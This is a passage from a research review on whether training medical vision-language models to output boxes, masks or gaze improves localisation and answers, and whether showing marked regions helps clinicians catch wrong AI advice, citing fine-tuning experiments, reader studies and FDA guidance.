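That comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways and compared the results with the original model. All three fine-tuned versions trained on the same 7,765 question-answer pairs, 5,972 from SLAKE and 1,793 from VQA-RAD. The answer-only version trained on nothing else. The true-box version also trained on 1,391 requests to locate something in an image, with SLAKE's annotated box as the correct reply. These requests made up about 15% of its training examples.

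The shuffled-box version is a control. It also trained on location requests, but with the boxes mixed up, so a request for the liver might come with a lung's box. Mismatched boxes can teach a model how to write a box but not where to put it, so if the true-box version locates things better, the correct locations must be the reason.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mean IoU | Acc@0.5 | SLAKE, open-ended recall | SLAKE, closed-ended accuracy | VQA-RAD, open-ended recall |
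|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.111 | 4.1% | 37.2% | 64.6% | 38.1% |
| Answers only | no boxes | 0.0% | 80.0% | 77.1% | 29.0% |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.021 | 0.2% | 80.3% | 79.7% | 29.7% |
| Answers and true boxes | 0.390 | 40.2% | 83.0% | 78.4% | 29.0% |

The answer-only version gave no readable box for any of the 418 location requests. It replied with text such as "Left Lung" instead, and a second training run with a different random seed had the same result. Its SLAKE answers had improved greatly, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the failure.

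After training on data with shuffled boxes, the model drew a box for all 418 requests, but its mean IoU was 0.021. This was lower than the original model's score and the 0.10 obtained by placing the same central box on every image.

Training on the true boxes raised mean IoU to 0.390. The relative gain was largest for the smallest quarter of the targets, where the score rose from 0.012 to 0.237, compared with 0.056 for GPT-5.5. The model trained on true boxes also left the box out on 93% of questions that weren't about a location, while the model trained on shuffled boxes drew one for every question.

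On SLAKE's questions, the true-box version scored slightly higher than the first answer-only run. But the second answer-only run scored 83.0% on open-ended questions and 80.1% on closed-ended ones, as good as or better than the true-box version. Two runs of the same training can therefore differ as much as the two kinds of training do. There is no sign that the true boxes helped or harmed the answers.

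The jump in open-ended recall from 37.2% to over 80% is also weaker evidence of medical skill than it seems. On VQA-RAD, open-ended recall fell by about 9 points in all three fine-tuned versions, even though the training included VQA-RAD questions. Chen and colleagues think the models adopted SLAKE's style of answering, because most of the training questions came from SLAKE. Their score counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so matching a data set's phrasing can raise it a lot.

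### What the experiment leaves open

Nearly half of the test images for localisation (81 of 168) were also in the training data. On the images it had not seen, the true-box version had a mean IoU of 0.360 and an Acc@0.5 of 36.4%. If the requests were spread evenly over the images, its mean IoU on the images it had seen was about 0.42, so memorised images explain little of the gain.

Typical anatomy could explain more of the result. The unseen images still come from SLAKE, so a model that learned each organ's usual position in that dataset could score fairly well without relying much on the patient's own image. The shuffled-box control doesn't rule this out if it mixed boxes from different organs. A better control would shuffle boxes only within an organ, so that a request for the liver would be paired with the box from another patient's liver. If a model trained on those boxes also scored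 around 0.36, it would have learned where organs usually are, and the true boxes would have added nothing specific to the patient.

It is also unclear what the answer-only version lost. It may still have been able to find the liver but stopped writing coordinates because every reply in its training data was short text. Comparing it with the shuffled-box version doesn't help, because that version was trained on wrong locations. One way to test this would be to train the answer-only version on a few dozen true boxes. If it quickly recovered the original model's score, the ability was probably still there.

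Chen and colleagues describe their work as a controlled case study, and it covers only one base model and one mixture of data. It shows that answer-only training can make a model stop writing boxes and that a small share of true boxes can prevent this. It can't show how often that happens. A model with more practice at writing boxes might continue to write them, and a model trained on a larger or more varied set of boxes might also answer more accurately.

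### From familiar sources to new ones

The gain in localisation, at least, is easy to reproduce on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues tested how much of it remains when the images come from elsewhere. They trained LocAnyMed on about 210,000 records, then tested it on new images from the same sources and on data sets it had never trained on. They checked file names and image fingerprints to make sure that no image appeared in both the training and test data. For comparison, they used LocAnyMed's box data to train Grounding DINO and five closed-set detectors, which recognise only a fixed list of categories.

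| F1 at IoU 0.5 | Training sources, new images | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| LocAnyMed | 85.6% | 33.6% |
| LocateAnything (LocAnyMed before medical training) | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (no added training) | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| Grounding DINO | 51.2% | 20.1% |
| LW-DETR, best version | 82.6% | 1.4% |
| EdgeCrafter | 80.0% | 1.9% |
| YOLO26 | 78.6% | 0.8% |
| DETR-R50 | 45.7% | 12.9% |

Medical training raised LocAnyMed's score by 75 points on familiar sources and by 22 points on new ones. On the new sources, it still scored less than 5 points higher than GPT-5.5, which had no such training.

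The average also combines very different results for different types of image. On new sources, LocAnyMed scores 78.4% on optical images of polyps, and GPT-5.5 scores 37.0%. On X-rays, the scores are 23.5% and 12.1%, and on ultrasound they are almost level at 57.9% and 56.6%. On CT, LocAnyMed drops from 73.9% to 11.4%, below GPT-5.5's 15.5%.

The fall on the new CT sources is odd. GPT-5.5 does twice as well on them as on the old ones, so the new targets can't be much harder in themselves, and an organ doesn't look very different from one hospital's scanner to another's. The fall may come partly from how each data set's slices were converted to images. A model that had learned the contrast and orientation typical of particular data sets could do worse when either changes.

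More training didn't help with new sources. Between 500 and 1,500 training steps, LocAnyMed's F1 score, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, rose from 66.3% to 69.2% on familiar sources but fell from 20.4% to 19.1% on new ones. By then the model was mostly learning details of its training data sets.

Training the model to write a short rationale before the box raised F1 on new sources from 33.6% to 34.5%, and from 33.9% to 35.5% in the version with separate weights for each type of image. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that rationales make the model more robust. But F1 on new sources varied by about 2 points between saved versions of LocAnyMed from a single training run, so gains this small are weak evidence. The rationales also made the version with separate weights almost five times slower.

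The detectors' drop from about 80% to about 1% is weaker support for language-based models than it first appears. Four of the five closed-set detectors scored between 61% and 82% on polyps from new sources, but almost exactly zero on ultrasound and X-rays. Even a detector that was much less accurate on the new images would get some boxes right in more than 20,000 ultrasound requests, and DETR-R50, trained on the same data, scored 36% on those. The zeros could come from mismatched category names between data sets, or from a confidence cut-off that discarded every box. Until someone checks, they are poor evidence that detectors fail on images from new hospitals.

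### Training on descriptions

Most localisation data sets pair a box with a bare label such as "lesion". That teaches a model to find lesions in general, but a doctor may want the small one near the edge of the lung, not the large one in the middle. *MedGround* presents a way to produce more specific requests from existing data.

The method starts from masks that experts drew for eight public data sets, covering skin photographs, microscopy, ultrasound and CT. A program converts each mask to a box and calculates its size, shape and position. A VLM then writes a request that describes one or more of the boxed regions. The VLM can't misplace a box, because the box comes from the expert's mask, but it can describe the region badly.

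Three rounds of automatic checks remove bad examples. A program first rejects replies in the wrong format, then descriptions that contradict the measurements, such as "small" for a large region. Finally, another VLM checks whether the description fits the boxed region and nothing else in the image. About 80% of the examples pass, which leaves 25,420 for training and 10,060 for testing.

Three trained annotators then reviewed the test examples, and a majority accepted 78% of them. The rate ranged from 95% for skin lesions to 43% for one set of bacteria images. Most rejected examples were ambiguous, such as a request for a round, dark nucleus that could match a dozen nuclei in the same image. *MedGround* evaluates models only on the accepted examples. No human filtered the training examples, so a similar share of them was probably flawed.

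(The automatic judge had its own trouble with left and right. On chest X-ray examples that mentioned a side, it accepted 89% without a reminder of how X-rays display the two sides, and 97% with one.)

Fine-tuning on this data improved all 12 models tested, on nearly every data set. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 81.0% on ultrasound images taken during labour, and from 11.1% to 30.1% on lung infections in CT. On skin lesions, where it started at 81.7%, it gained less than 5 points. Some of the largest gains probably come partly from learning the output format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which normally writes coordinates in pixels rather than on the 1,000-point scale used here, went from 0.1% to 77.1% on the same ultrasound images.

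The most useful experiment in *MedGround* compares training on full descriptions of the target with training on the same task using only category names. In the test, models got credit only if they found both of two different targets in the same image. On the ultrasound images, InternVL3.5 scored 11.0% without fine-tuning, 15.2% after training on category names and 79.2% after training on descriptions. The gap between the two kinds of training was smaller for Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 21.5%, 45.3% and 53.5% in the same three conditions.

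This is good evidence that a model can learn to connect a description to a region, which is partly a gain in semantic grounding. But the comparison favours the description-trained models, because the test requests have the same style as their training data. A test with requests written by doctors would show how much of the advantage depends on that style. The fine-tuned models also improved on QaTa-COV19, a set of chest X-rays not used in training, so they didn't only memorise their own data sets. *MedGround* scores boxes, not medical answers, so it can't show whether a model that finds the right lesion also answers questions about it better.

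### Do the answers improve as well?

To isolate the effect of training on regions, researchers have to compare two models that differ only in that training. *Localizing Before Answering* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this comparison with LobA, a system built on LLaVA-Med, an older medical model. The researchers tested LobA on the paper's own benchmark, HEAL-MedVQA, which has about 67,000 questions on chest X-rays from two collections, MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR. A typical question is whether the right lower lung shows pneumonia.

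LobA finds the relevant area itself. It first writes where the area is, ending with a special marker. As in VividMed, a segmentation model turns the marker's hidden state into a mask. Unlike VividMed, LobA then uses the mask to change how it answers. It increases the vision encoder's attention to patches inside the mask and favours words that this makes more likely.

Nguyen and colleagues scored three versions, all fine-tuned on the benchmark's training questions. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how well the diseases in a model's answer match those in the reference.

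| LLaVA-Med trained on | MIMIC, yes/no | MIMIC, open-ended | VinDr, yes/no | VinDr, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.722 | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.523 |
| Answers and masks | 0.727 | 0.544 | 0.724 | 0.511 |
| Answers and masks, with highlighting (LobA) | 0.752 | 0.581 | 0.728 | 0.542 |

Learning to produce masks barely changed the answers, with two scores rising and two falling. The gains were clearer when the model also used its mask to direct attention, but they were at most 0.037. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that true boxes barely improved the answers. A model can learn to state a location as a separate skill, with little effect on its answers.

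The highlighting may help because it directs the model to the right place, but the experiment doesn't prove this. Nguyen and colleagues did not test highlighting the wrong region, which would show whether the location matters. They did test Prompt Highlighter, a method that normally needs a person to mark the region, on LLaVA-Med without any mask training, and it produced about 40% of LobA's gain on the MIMIC questions. So part of the benefit is available without teaching the model to locate anything.

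HEAL-MedVQA also measures what the answers depend on, in two ways. Both start from questions to which the model correctly answered "yes".

- **Changing the question.** A program replaces the disease or the body part with another, and counts how often the answer becomes "no".
- **Changing the image.** A program takes the same body part from an X-ray without that diagnosis and pastes it over the original. If the question was about pneumonia in the left lower lung, the patient now has a left lower lung from someone without pneumonia, and the answer should become "no".

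The image test comes closer to testing the relevant region than swapping the whole X-ray, because the rest of the patient stays the same. In the three-way comparison, changing the image changed 74.3% of answers with answer training, 73.8% with masks added and 75.9% with highlighting. Changing the question changed 76.3%, 77.2% and 79.7%, respectively. The main results give lower image-test figures on MIMIC, at 69.6% for answer training and 73.4% for highlighting.

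These differences are small, and the image test lacks a control. A pasted lung may have visible edges, and a model could answer "no" because the picture looks wrong. Pasting in a lung from another patient with the same disease would measure the effect of the pasting itself. Lotfinia and colleagues used a similar control when they swapped whole X-rays that had the same label.

The high starting point is more interesting than the gains. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test, LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, so it never changed its answer. After fine-tuning on HEAL-MedVQA's questions, many of which ask about diseases that aren't there, it changed about 70% of its answers when the relevant body part was replaced. The two tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary training on answers to well-chosen questions can do more to make a model use the image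 than training it to draw masks.

### Regions as one stage of training

RadSight offers a second controlled comparison, with far more data. Liu and colleagues first trained it to match images to reports. A perception stage then added 4.56 million examples, of which 1.19 million trained the model to output a box, 1.18 million to identify what is inside a given box, and 2.19 million to describe properties such as a lesion's size or density. Next, it was trained with 3 million diagnosis examples and about 363,000 report-writing examples. To see what the perception and diagnosis stages contribute, the researchers left out one or both.

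| Stages after the initial matching | Disease prediction | Anomaly detection (AUROC) | Findings in reports (F1) | CT-SpatialVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | 15.9% | 41.7% |
| Perception | – | – | 26.2% | 41.2% |
| Diagnosis | 54.0% | 77.4% | 32.4% | 37.1% |
| Perception and diagnosis | 56.2% | 81.1% | 36.5% | 44.3% |

(AUROC is the probability that the model gives a scan with the disease a higher score than a scan without it, so guessing gives 50%.)

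The last column best tests whether the training carries over to new kinds of questions, because RadSight wasn't trained on CT-SpatialVQA, a set of questions about 3D scans. The perception stage alone didn't help there, and the diagnosis stage alone lowered the score by 4.6 points. With both stages, the score was 7.2 points higher than with diagnosis alone. Adding perception to diagnosis also improved the other three measures by 2 to 4 points.

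Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that perception and diagnosis complement each other, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that learning to perceive improves answers. But the results don't isolate the effect of training on boxes. Almost half of the perception examples are questions about lesion properties, which resemble ordinary medical questions much more than requests for coordinates do. The versions with a perception stage also saw millions more examples. Replacing only the 2.4 million region examples with the same number of other questions would show what the regions contribute.

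RadSight's headline scores on public benchmarks are even harder to interpret because, for most of them, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's own training questions. On DeepTumorVQA, a set of questions about tumours in CT, RadSight-4B scores 73.4% with this fine-tuning and 44.8% without it. Lingshu-7B, the best of the other models tested without fine-tuning, scores 39.6%. The lead of about 5 points better reflects what RadSight learned in its four training stages, though its training shares a data source with DeepTumorVQA, an advantage the other models may not have had.

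The architecture seems to matter less than the data, at least for localisation. An ordinary Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on the same examples reached a mean IoU of 46.4%, compared with 49.5% for RadSight, which has two specialised encoders.

### Gains that come as a package

Other projects report better answers after training with regions, but they changed several things at once. In *Localization Lens for Improving Medical Vision-Language Models*, Farooq, Taj and colleagues (2026) trained their model on extra versions of each image. Some have coloured overlays marking the structures a segmentation program found, and others have the background blacked out. After training, the model needs only the original image.

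This method raised the accuracy of SmolVLM, a small general model, from 55.4% to 61.6% on VQA-RAD. The 6.2-point gain is the largest that Farooq and colleagues attribute to better handling of anatomy and position. But they also added a step that rearranges the image data into fewer tokens, and used a different loss in the first phase of training. The extra images alone raised accuracy to 57.3%, a gain of 1.9 points. Accuracy was 58.8% with the extra images and the token step, and 57.7% with the extra images and the new loss.

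The experiment did not include a model with the token step and the new loss but only the original images, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 4.3 points depends on marking the structures. Farooq and colleagues found improvements of up to 8% on questions about anatomy and position, where better localisation should help most. However, they never had the model output a location, so the experiment can't show that its localisation improved. The overlays may have helped only as extra training data, as cropped or recoloured copies of images often do.

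In *Seeing through experts' eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained GazeX on eye-tracking recordings of five radiologists reading chest X-rays, with more than 30,000 key frames. The model learns which regions the radiologists looked at and in what order. Unlike a box around a finding, gaze recordings also cover healthy tissue. For example, a radiologist who suspects fluid at the base of one lung will usually check the other side for comparison.

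GazeX learned to imitate radiologists' gaze quite well. When Lee and colleagues gave it the findings, the gaze positions it predicted correlated with the real ones at about 0.63, both horizontally and vertically. Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on boxes drawn from the same gaze data, reached 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically. GazeX's boxes were better than those of the general medical models it was compared with, though they tended to be too wide, as one would expect from a model that learned from gaze.

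GazeX answered 65.1% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, the highest overall score among the models compared. It was right 90.2% of the time about whether an abnormality was present, but only 59.4% of the time about which abnormality it was. Lee and colleagues attribute GazeX's performance to its use of radiologists' viewing patterns. The comparison can't confirm this because the other models, including LLaVA-Med and RadFM, also differ from GazeX in training data and design.

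Removing parts of the gaze training one at a time made GazeX worse at classifying diseases and writing reports, which is some evidence that the gaze data helps with medical interpretation. Repeating the experiment with medical questions, or with gaze recordings attached to the wrong X-rays, would test whether the gaze data also improves answers.

### When training rewards only the answer

Fine-tuning on answers can remove a model's boxes, as the first experiment showed. Reinforcement learning can have a less visible effect. The model tries out answers, a program checks them against the reference, and the training makes the correct ones more likely. A correct "yes" earns the same reward whether the model saw the nodule or relied on the wording of the question. If the wording predicts the answer well in the training data, the model can earn more reward while using the image less.

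Zafar and colleagues reported in March 2026 that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on medical questions but lowered image sensitivity, which measures how often changing the image changes the answer, to 39.8%. The fall is more informative than the 39.8% figure because a model that reads two images correctly may still give the same answer to both.

Part of the fall could also have a harmless cause. A model that gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities may change its answer after almost any disturbance, and training that widens the gap between them will reduce those random changes. Same-label and opposite-label swaps, like those of Lotfinia and colleagues, would distinguish this effect from a real failure to use the image.

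In July, Zafar and colleagues tried to correct the problem with hard-negative contrastive training. Contrastive training teaches a model to tell matching examples from mismatched ones, and a hard negative is a mismatch that is easily confused with a match. For a medical question, this could be an X-ray that looks much like the original but changes the answer. The wording of the question doesn't distinguish the two, so the model has to use the image.

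The reported gain on the main measure was 6.7 points, but the samples were small. On a test of 150 questions, for example, a gain of that size would mean about 10 more correct answers. Results on secondary measures were mixed. The approach is promising mainly because it targets the cause of the problem by making the shortcut useless during training.

Training on pairs of X-rays from different patients still wouldn't guarantee that the model uses the right part of the image, since the two X-rays differ in many places. Xiong and colleagues' edited X-rays, with only the boxed finding removed, could serve as harder negative examples. A model trained to answer "yes" to the original and "no" to the edited copy would have little except the finding to tell them apart, provided that the editing left no traces.

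## Does showing the region help a clinician catch a wrong answer?

Showing the region sometimes helps a clinician catch a wrong answer, but a plausible region can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Most of the evidence comes from older AI systems or simulated advice, so it is only a rough guide to how clinicians would use a current VLM.

### Why a box might help

A correct box reduces how much a clinician has to search. In the opening case, a radiologist could check the "yes" by looking first at the box around the nodule. A box in the wrong place might also be a warning, because an answer based on the wrong part of the image may well be wrong. Xiong and colleagues hope that showing visual evidence will let clinicians check a model's reasoning before acting on it, but add that it is no substitute for clinical judgement.

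A correct box saves the clinician time regardless of how the model reached its answer. But a misplaced box is a useful warning of a wrong answer only if the box and the answer come from the same evidence, because then they tend to be wrong together.

Chen and colleagues asked for boxes and answers in separate prompts, so nothing forced the two to agree. On SLAKE, GPT-5.5 got about 80% of closed-ended answers right and 18% of boxes, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, 100 answers shown with boxes would divide up like this:

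| | Right box | Wrong box |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 14 | 66 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 16 |

Of the 82 answers with a wrong box, 16 (20%) are wrong. The error rate for all 100 answers is the same, so a wrong box doesn't help the radiologist judge whether the answer is wrong. Even if every wrong answer came with a wrong box, only 20 of the 82 (24%) would be wrong. A radiologist who rechecked the image whenever the box was wrong would recheck most of the images.

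Now suppose a better model draws the right box for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. With the same 80 right answers, 22 boxes would be wrong, and 14 of those would come with a wrong answer. A wrong box would then mean a 64% chance of a wrong answer, which is well worth a second look. (An IoU of 0.5 is stricter than a radiologist needs, so the first calculation is somewhat too pessimistic about GPT-5.5.)

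Current models show little sign of meeting the condition. In cases where Xiong and colleagues knew which region an answer depended on, the boxes that models gave as evidence barely overlapped it. According to *MedXplain-VQA* (2025), most medical VQA systems do nothing to keep the regions they highlight consistent with what influenced the answer.

Having the model write the box before the answer doesn't guarantee that the two are linked either. *S-Chain* (2025) examined whether the written reasoning of ExGra-Med, a medical model, follows the regions it is supposed to use. When the training text gave the boxes as coordinates, the model often named the anatomy in its reasoning but paid little attention to the coordinates. A model trained only on answers may not write a box at all.

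### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong boxes

An answer and its box can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The names in the table come from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), which uses them for explanations in general.

| Answer | Box | Example | What a clinician would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right ("convincing") | The model reports a nodule and boxes it | See the nodule and agree |
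| Right | Wrong ("confusing") | The model reports a nodule but boxes clear lung on the other side | Reject a correct answer, or search the whole X-ray |
| Wrong | Wrong ("revealing") | The model reports a nodule in a healthy patient and boxes clear lung | Reject the answer, or search the whole X-ray |
| Wrong | Right ("misleading") | The model boxes a tumour but calls it pneumonia | See a real abnormality and perhaps accept the wrong name for it |

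When a model reports a nodule but its box contains only clear lung, the clinician can't tell from the box whether the answer is wrong or the nodule is elsewhere. A clinician who has learned to dismiss answers with bad boxes will dismiss the correct answer too, which harms the patient who has a nodule.

Convincing and misleading cases also look alike at first, because both boxes contain something abnormal. The box helps the clinician find the abnormality but not interpret it, so a misleading case is most dangerous for a reader who isn't sure how to tell pneumonia from a tumour.

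The table leaves out two situations. A model may report a nodule in a healthy patient and box a blood vessel that looks like one, so the box seems correct even though no correct box exists. Or the model may say "no" when there is a nodule and draw no box.

Clinicians may also disagree about whether a box is right. In a study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists rated 120 boxes drawn by experts, and each accepted fewer than half. A clinician could therefore mistake a reasonable box for a sign that the model's answer is wrong.

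### Testing the four combinations

Kayser and colleagues tested all four combinations, with heatmaps and written explanations instead of boxes. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

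The AI's suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was, and Kayser and colleagues compared the better-rated half with the worse-rated half.

When good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, showing the heatmap and the text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Averaged over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. The researchers chose the cases to include a wide range of explanation quality, so this average doesn't predict what would happen in a hospital. The net effect there would depend on how often good explanations go with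 right answers.

The results for written explanations are especially relevant to VLMs, which usually explain their answers in fluent text. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap. This is the best evidence here that showing a region helps people catch errors, and it suggests that a location is most useful as a check on a persuasive written explanation. However, a heatmap is vaguer than a box, so boxes might not have the same effect.

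### Boxes and wrong advice

Clinicians often follow wrong AI advice even when no region is marked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggested category was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. Marking the region can help a clinician catch a wrong answer only if it overcomes this bias.

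In a 2022 experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, boxes drawn on chest X-rays did much more to reinforce a simulated AI's correct diagnoses than to expose its wrong ones. Physicians looked at each X-ray before receiving the AI's diagnosis, which was right for six of the eight X-rays. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the diagnosis, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

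| Physicians' accuracy | With boxes | With a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference for wrong advice could easily be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. That is useful when the advice is right, but a warning should make physicians slower to accept wrong advice.

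Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a good AI system, and a VLM's boxes would be less accurate. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

When the AI's advice was right, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped the radiologists only if it was low. But the researchers had drawn tighter boxes for the high-confidence advice, so the effect of confidence is hard to separate from the effect of a tighter box.

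A larger trial did compare AI models with and without image explanations. In it, 457 hospital clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A standard AI model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with image explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations.

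The explanations therefore recovered about two of the 11 points lost, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, gives a likely reason in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*: clinicians have to understand the explanation and what it conveys. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of healthy lung may recognise it as a bad sign, but a less experienced reader may assume that the AI has detected something subtle.

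False AI marks misled less experienced readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. The false marks pointed at harmless variations in the blood vessels that can resemble an aneurysm. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

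These false marks are like the box around a blood vessel that looks like a nodule. The marked location seemed to confirm the AI's claim for inexperienced readers. But the study compared AI marks with no AI, so it doesn't show whether the same claim without a mark would have misled them less easily.

### When there is no box to check

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared the same wrong advice with and without a box. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and in the last session it also drew a box on every X-ray it called abnormal. Its labels were deliberately wrong on 12 X-rays, with eight false alarms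 and four missed cancers. The analysis covers five radiologists, because a sixth had seen through the cover story.

| Radiologists' errors on the 12 X-rays | No AI | AI, no box | AI with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered a CT after a false alarm | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Missed a cancer that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

(The AI columns are for the sessions in which the radiologists believed that the AI's results would stay on file. When they believed the results would be deleted, they made fewer errors even without a box.)

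The false alarms are the most direct test of whether showing the region helps radiologists catch a wrong answer. In these cases, the AI marked a suspicious region in a patient without cancer, and the radiologists could look inside the box and dismiss it. They still ordered a CT about 80% of the time. This differed from the session without boxes by about two of 40 readings, which was not significant.

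In the session with boxes, the radiologists missed fewer of the cancers on X-rays that the AI had wrongly called normal. This is harder to explain, because those X-rays had no box in either session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the abnormal X-rays and left more attention for the rest. Practice could also explain it, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time. The improvement was also only two or three of 20 readings.

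A box also does little to help a radiologist check a "no" answer. The VLM could box the area the question covers, but for a question about the left lung that is the whole left lung, and the radiologist would still have to search all of it. Current models miss most small lesions, so a radiologist who checks only the boxes will miss them too.

### Does a box save time?

A box that doesn't expose any errors can still be useful if it lets clinicians confirm right answers faster. The physicians in the 2022 experiment spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes, compared with 23 seconds on advice with a typical example. Kayser and colleagues, who did include a condition without explanations, found that explanations slowed participants down. They took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the advice alone, 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with a heatmap and text. Participants had to look at the X-ray in any case,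 so the explanations gave them more to examine.

Clinicians expect boxes to save time. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses, including a box with a written report, which a VLM could produce. On a five-point scale for speed, this combination scored 3.82, a box alone 3.36 and no explanation 2.64. It also came first for being understandable, complete and usable in practice. These scores are opinions, since nobody timed the participants, and the examples were assembled for the survey rather than produced by one working system.

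The same participants often missed the AI's errors. They saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation, and across all kinds 50% trusted the wrong ones. Even with the top-rated box and report, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. With only two cases per explanation, one unusually easy or hard X-ray could change these figures a lot, so they can't show which explanation is safest.

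*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported a much larger time saving with a VLM that drafts reports on CT scans. Radiologists said they spent 13.13 minutes on a scan and its report with the AI and 26.25 minutes without it. They could copy and edit the draft, which probably accounts for much of the saving. But readers can also save time by checking less, and the researchers say that accuracy and safety need a separate evaluation. The radiologists also gave their views on whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions. Their views are a weak check for bias, because in the 2022 experiment the type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy without measurably changing how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

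### Preferring a map and catching an error

Liu and colleagues asked five experienced clinicians to assess VGRefine, their method for focusing a medical model's attention. For each of 20 questions from VGMED, the clinicians saw the image and two unlabelled heatmaps of the model's attention in random order, one from the original model and one after VGRefine. They chose the heatmap that appeared "more clinically reasonable and trustworthy", and preferred VGRefine's in 76% of cases (presumably 76 of 100 individual choices). They described its heatmaps as less noisy and better localised.

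This shows that the refined maps match clinicians' expectations more closely, but not that they would help anyone catch an error, because the clinicians never had to decide whether an answer was right. A method that always highlighted the organ named in the question would win most of these comparisons, and its maps would look equally good next to right and wrong answers.

A cleaner map could even make errors harder to catch. If a model gives a wrong answer because it relied on the wrong region, an accurate map should show that region, which would alert the clinician. VGRefine blocks attention, so some of the reduction in noise may follow directly from the method.

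Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, below no explanation at all, but they accepted the most wrong advice when given text alone. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate on average than the AI with text, although all the versions were equally accurate.

To test whether VGRefine's maps help clinicians catch wrong answers, researchers could show clinicians the same answers, half of them wrong, with the original map, the refined map or no map. They would count how many wrong answers the clinicians rejected and how many right ones they accepted. Both counts are necessary because a clinician who rejected every answer would catch every error. The same design would work for a VLM's boxes. According to *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Alfattni, 2026), a review of 111 publications, such studies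 are still less developed than the models themselves.

### What regulators ask of software that marks findings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already asks for something close to this test. Its guidance on computer-assisted detection covers software that draws a clinician's attention to parts of a medical image that may show an abnormality, for example by marking them. Developers have to measure how well the software detects abnormalities by itself, which includes defining how close a mark must be to the true lesion to count as correct. They generally also have to compare clinicians' performance with and without the marks, so a high IoU or a favourable survey would not be enough.

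The guidance is a poor fit for a system that answers open-ended questions. The FDA first issued it in 2012 for narrower products, such as software that marks lung nodules. A developer can test that software on X-rays with and without nodules and count the errors. Users may ask a VLM about any organ or disease, and good results on nodules are not evidence that it can answer questions about fractures. The FDA also treats software that only marks a finding differently from software that identifies what the finding is, and a VLM can do both in one reply.

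Whether a VLM needs the FDA's permission depends largely on what its developer intends it for. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software intended to analyse medical images, so a VLM sold for reading X-rays would normally count as a medical device. It is less clear whether a general chatbot counts when a doctor uploads an X-ray to it. For a product that does count, the most practical way to get permission is probably to limit it to a list of findings and test the answers and boxes for each.

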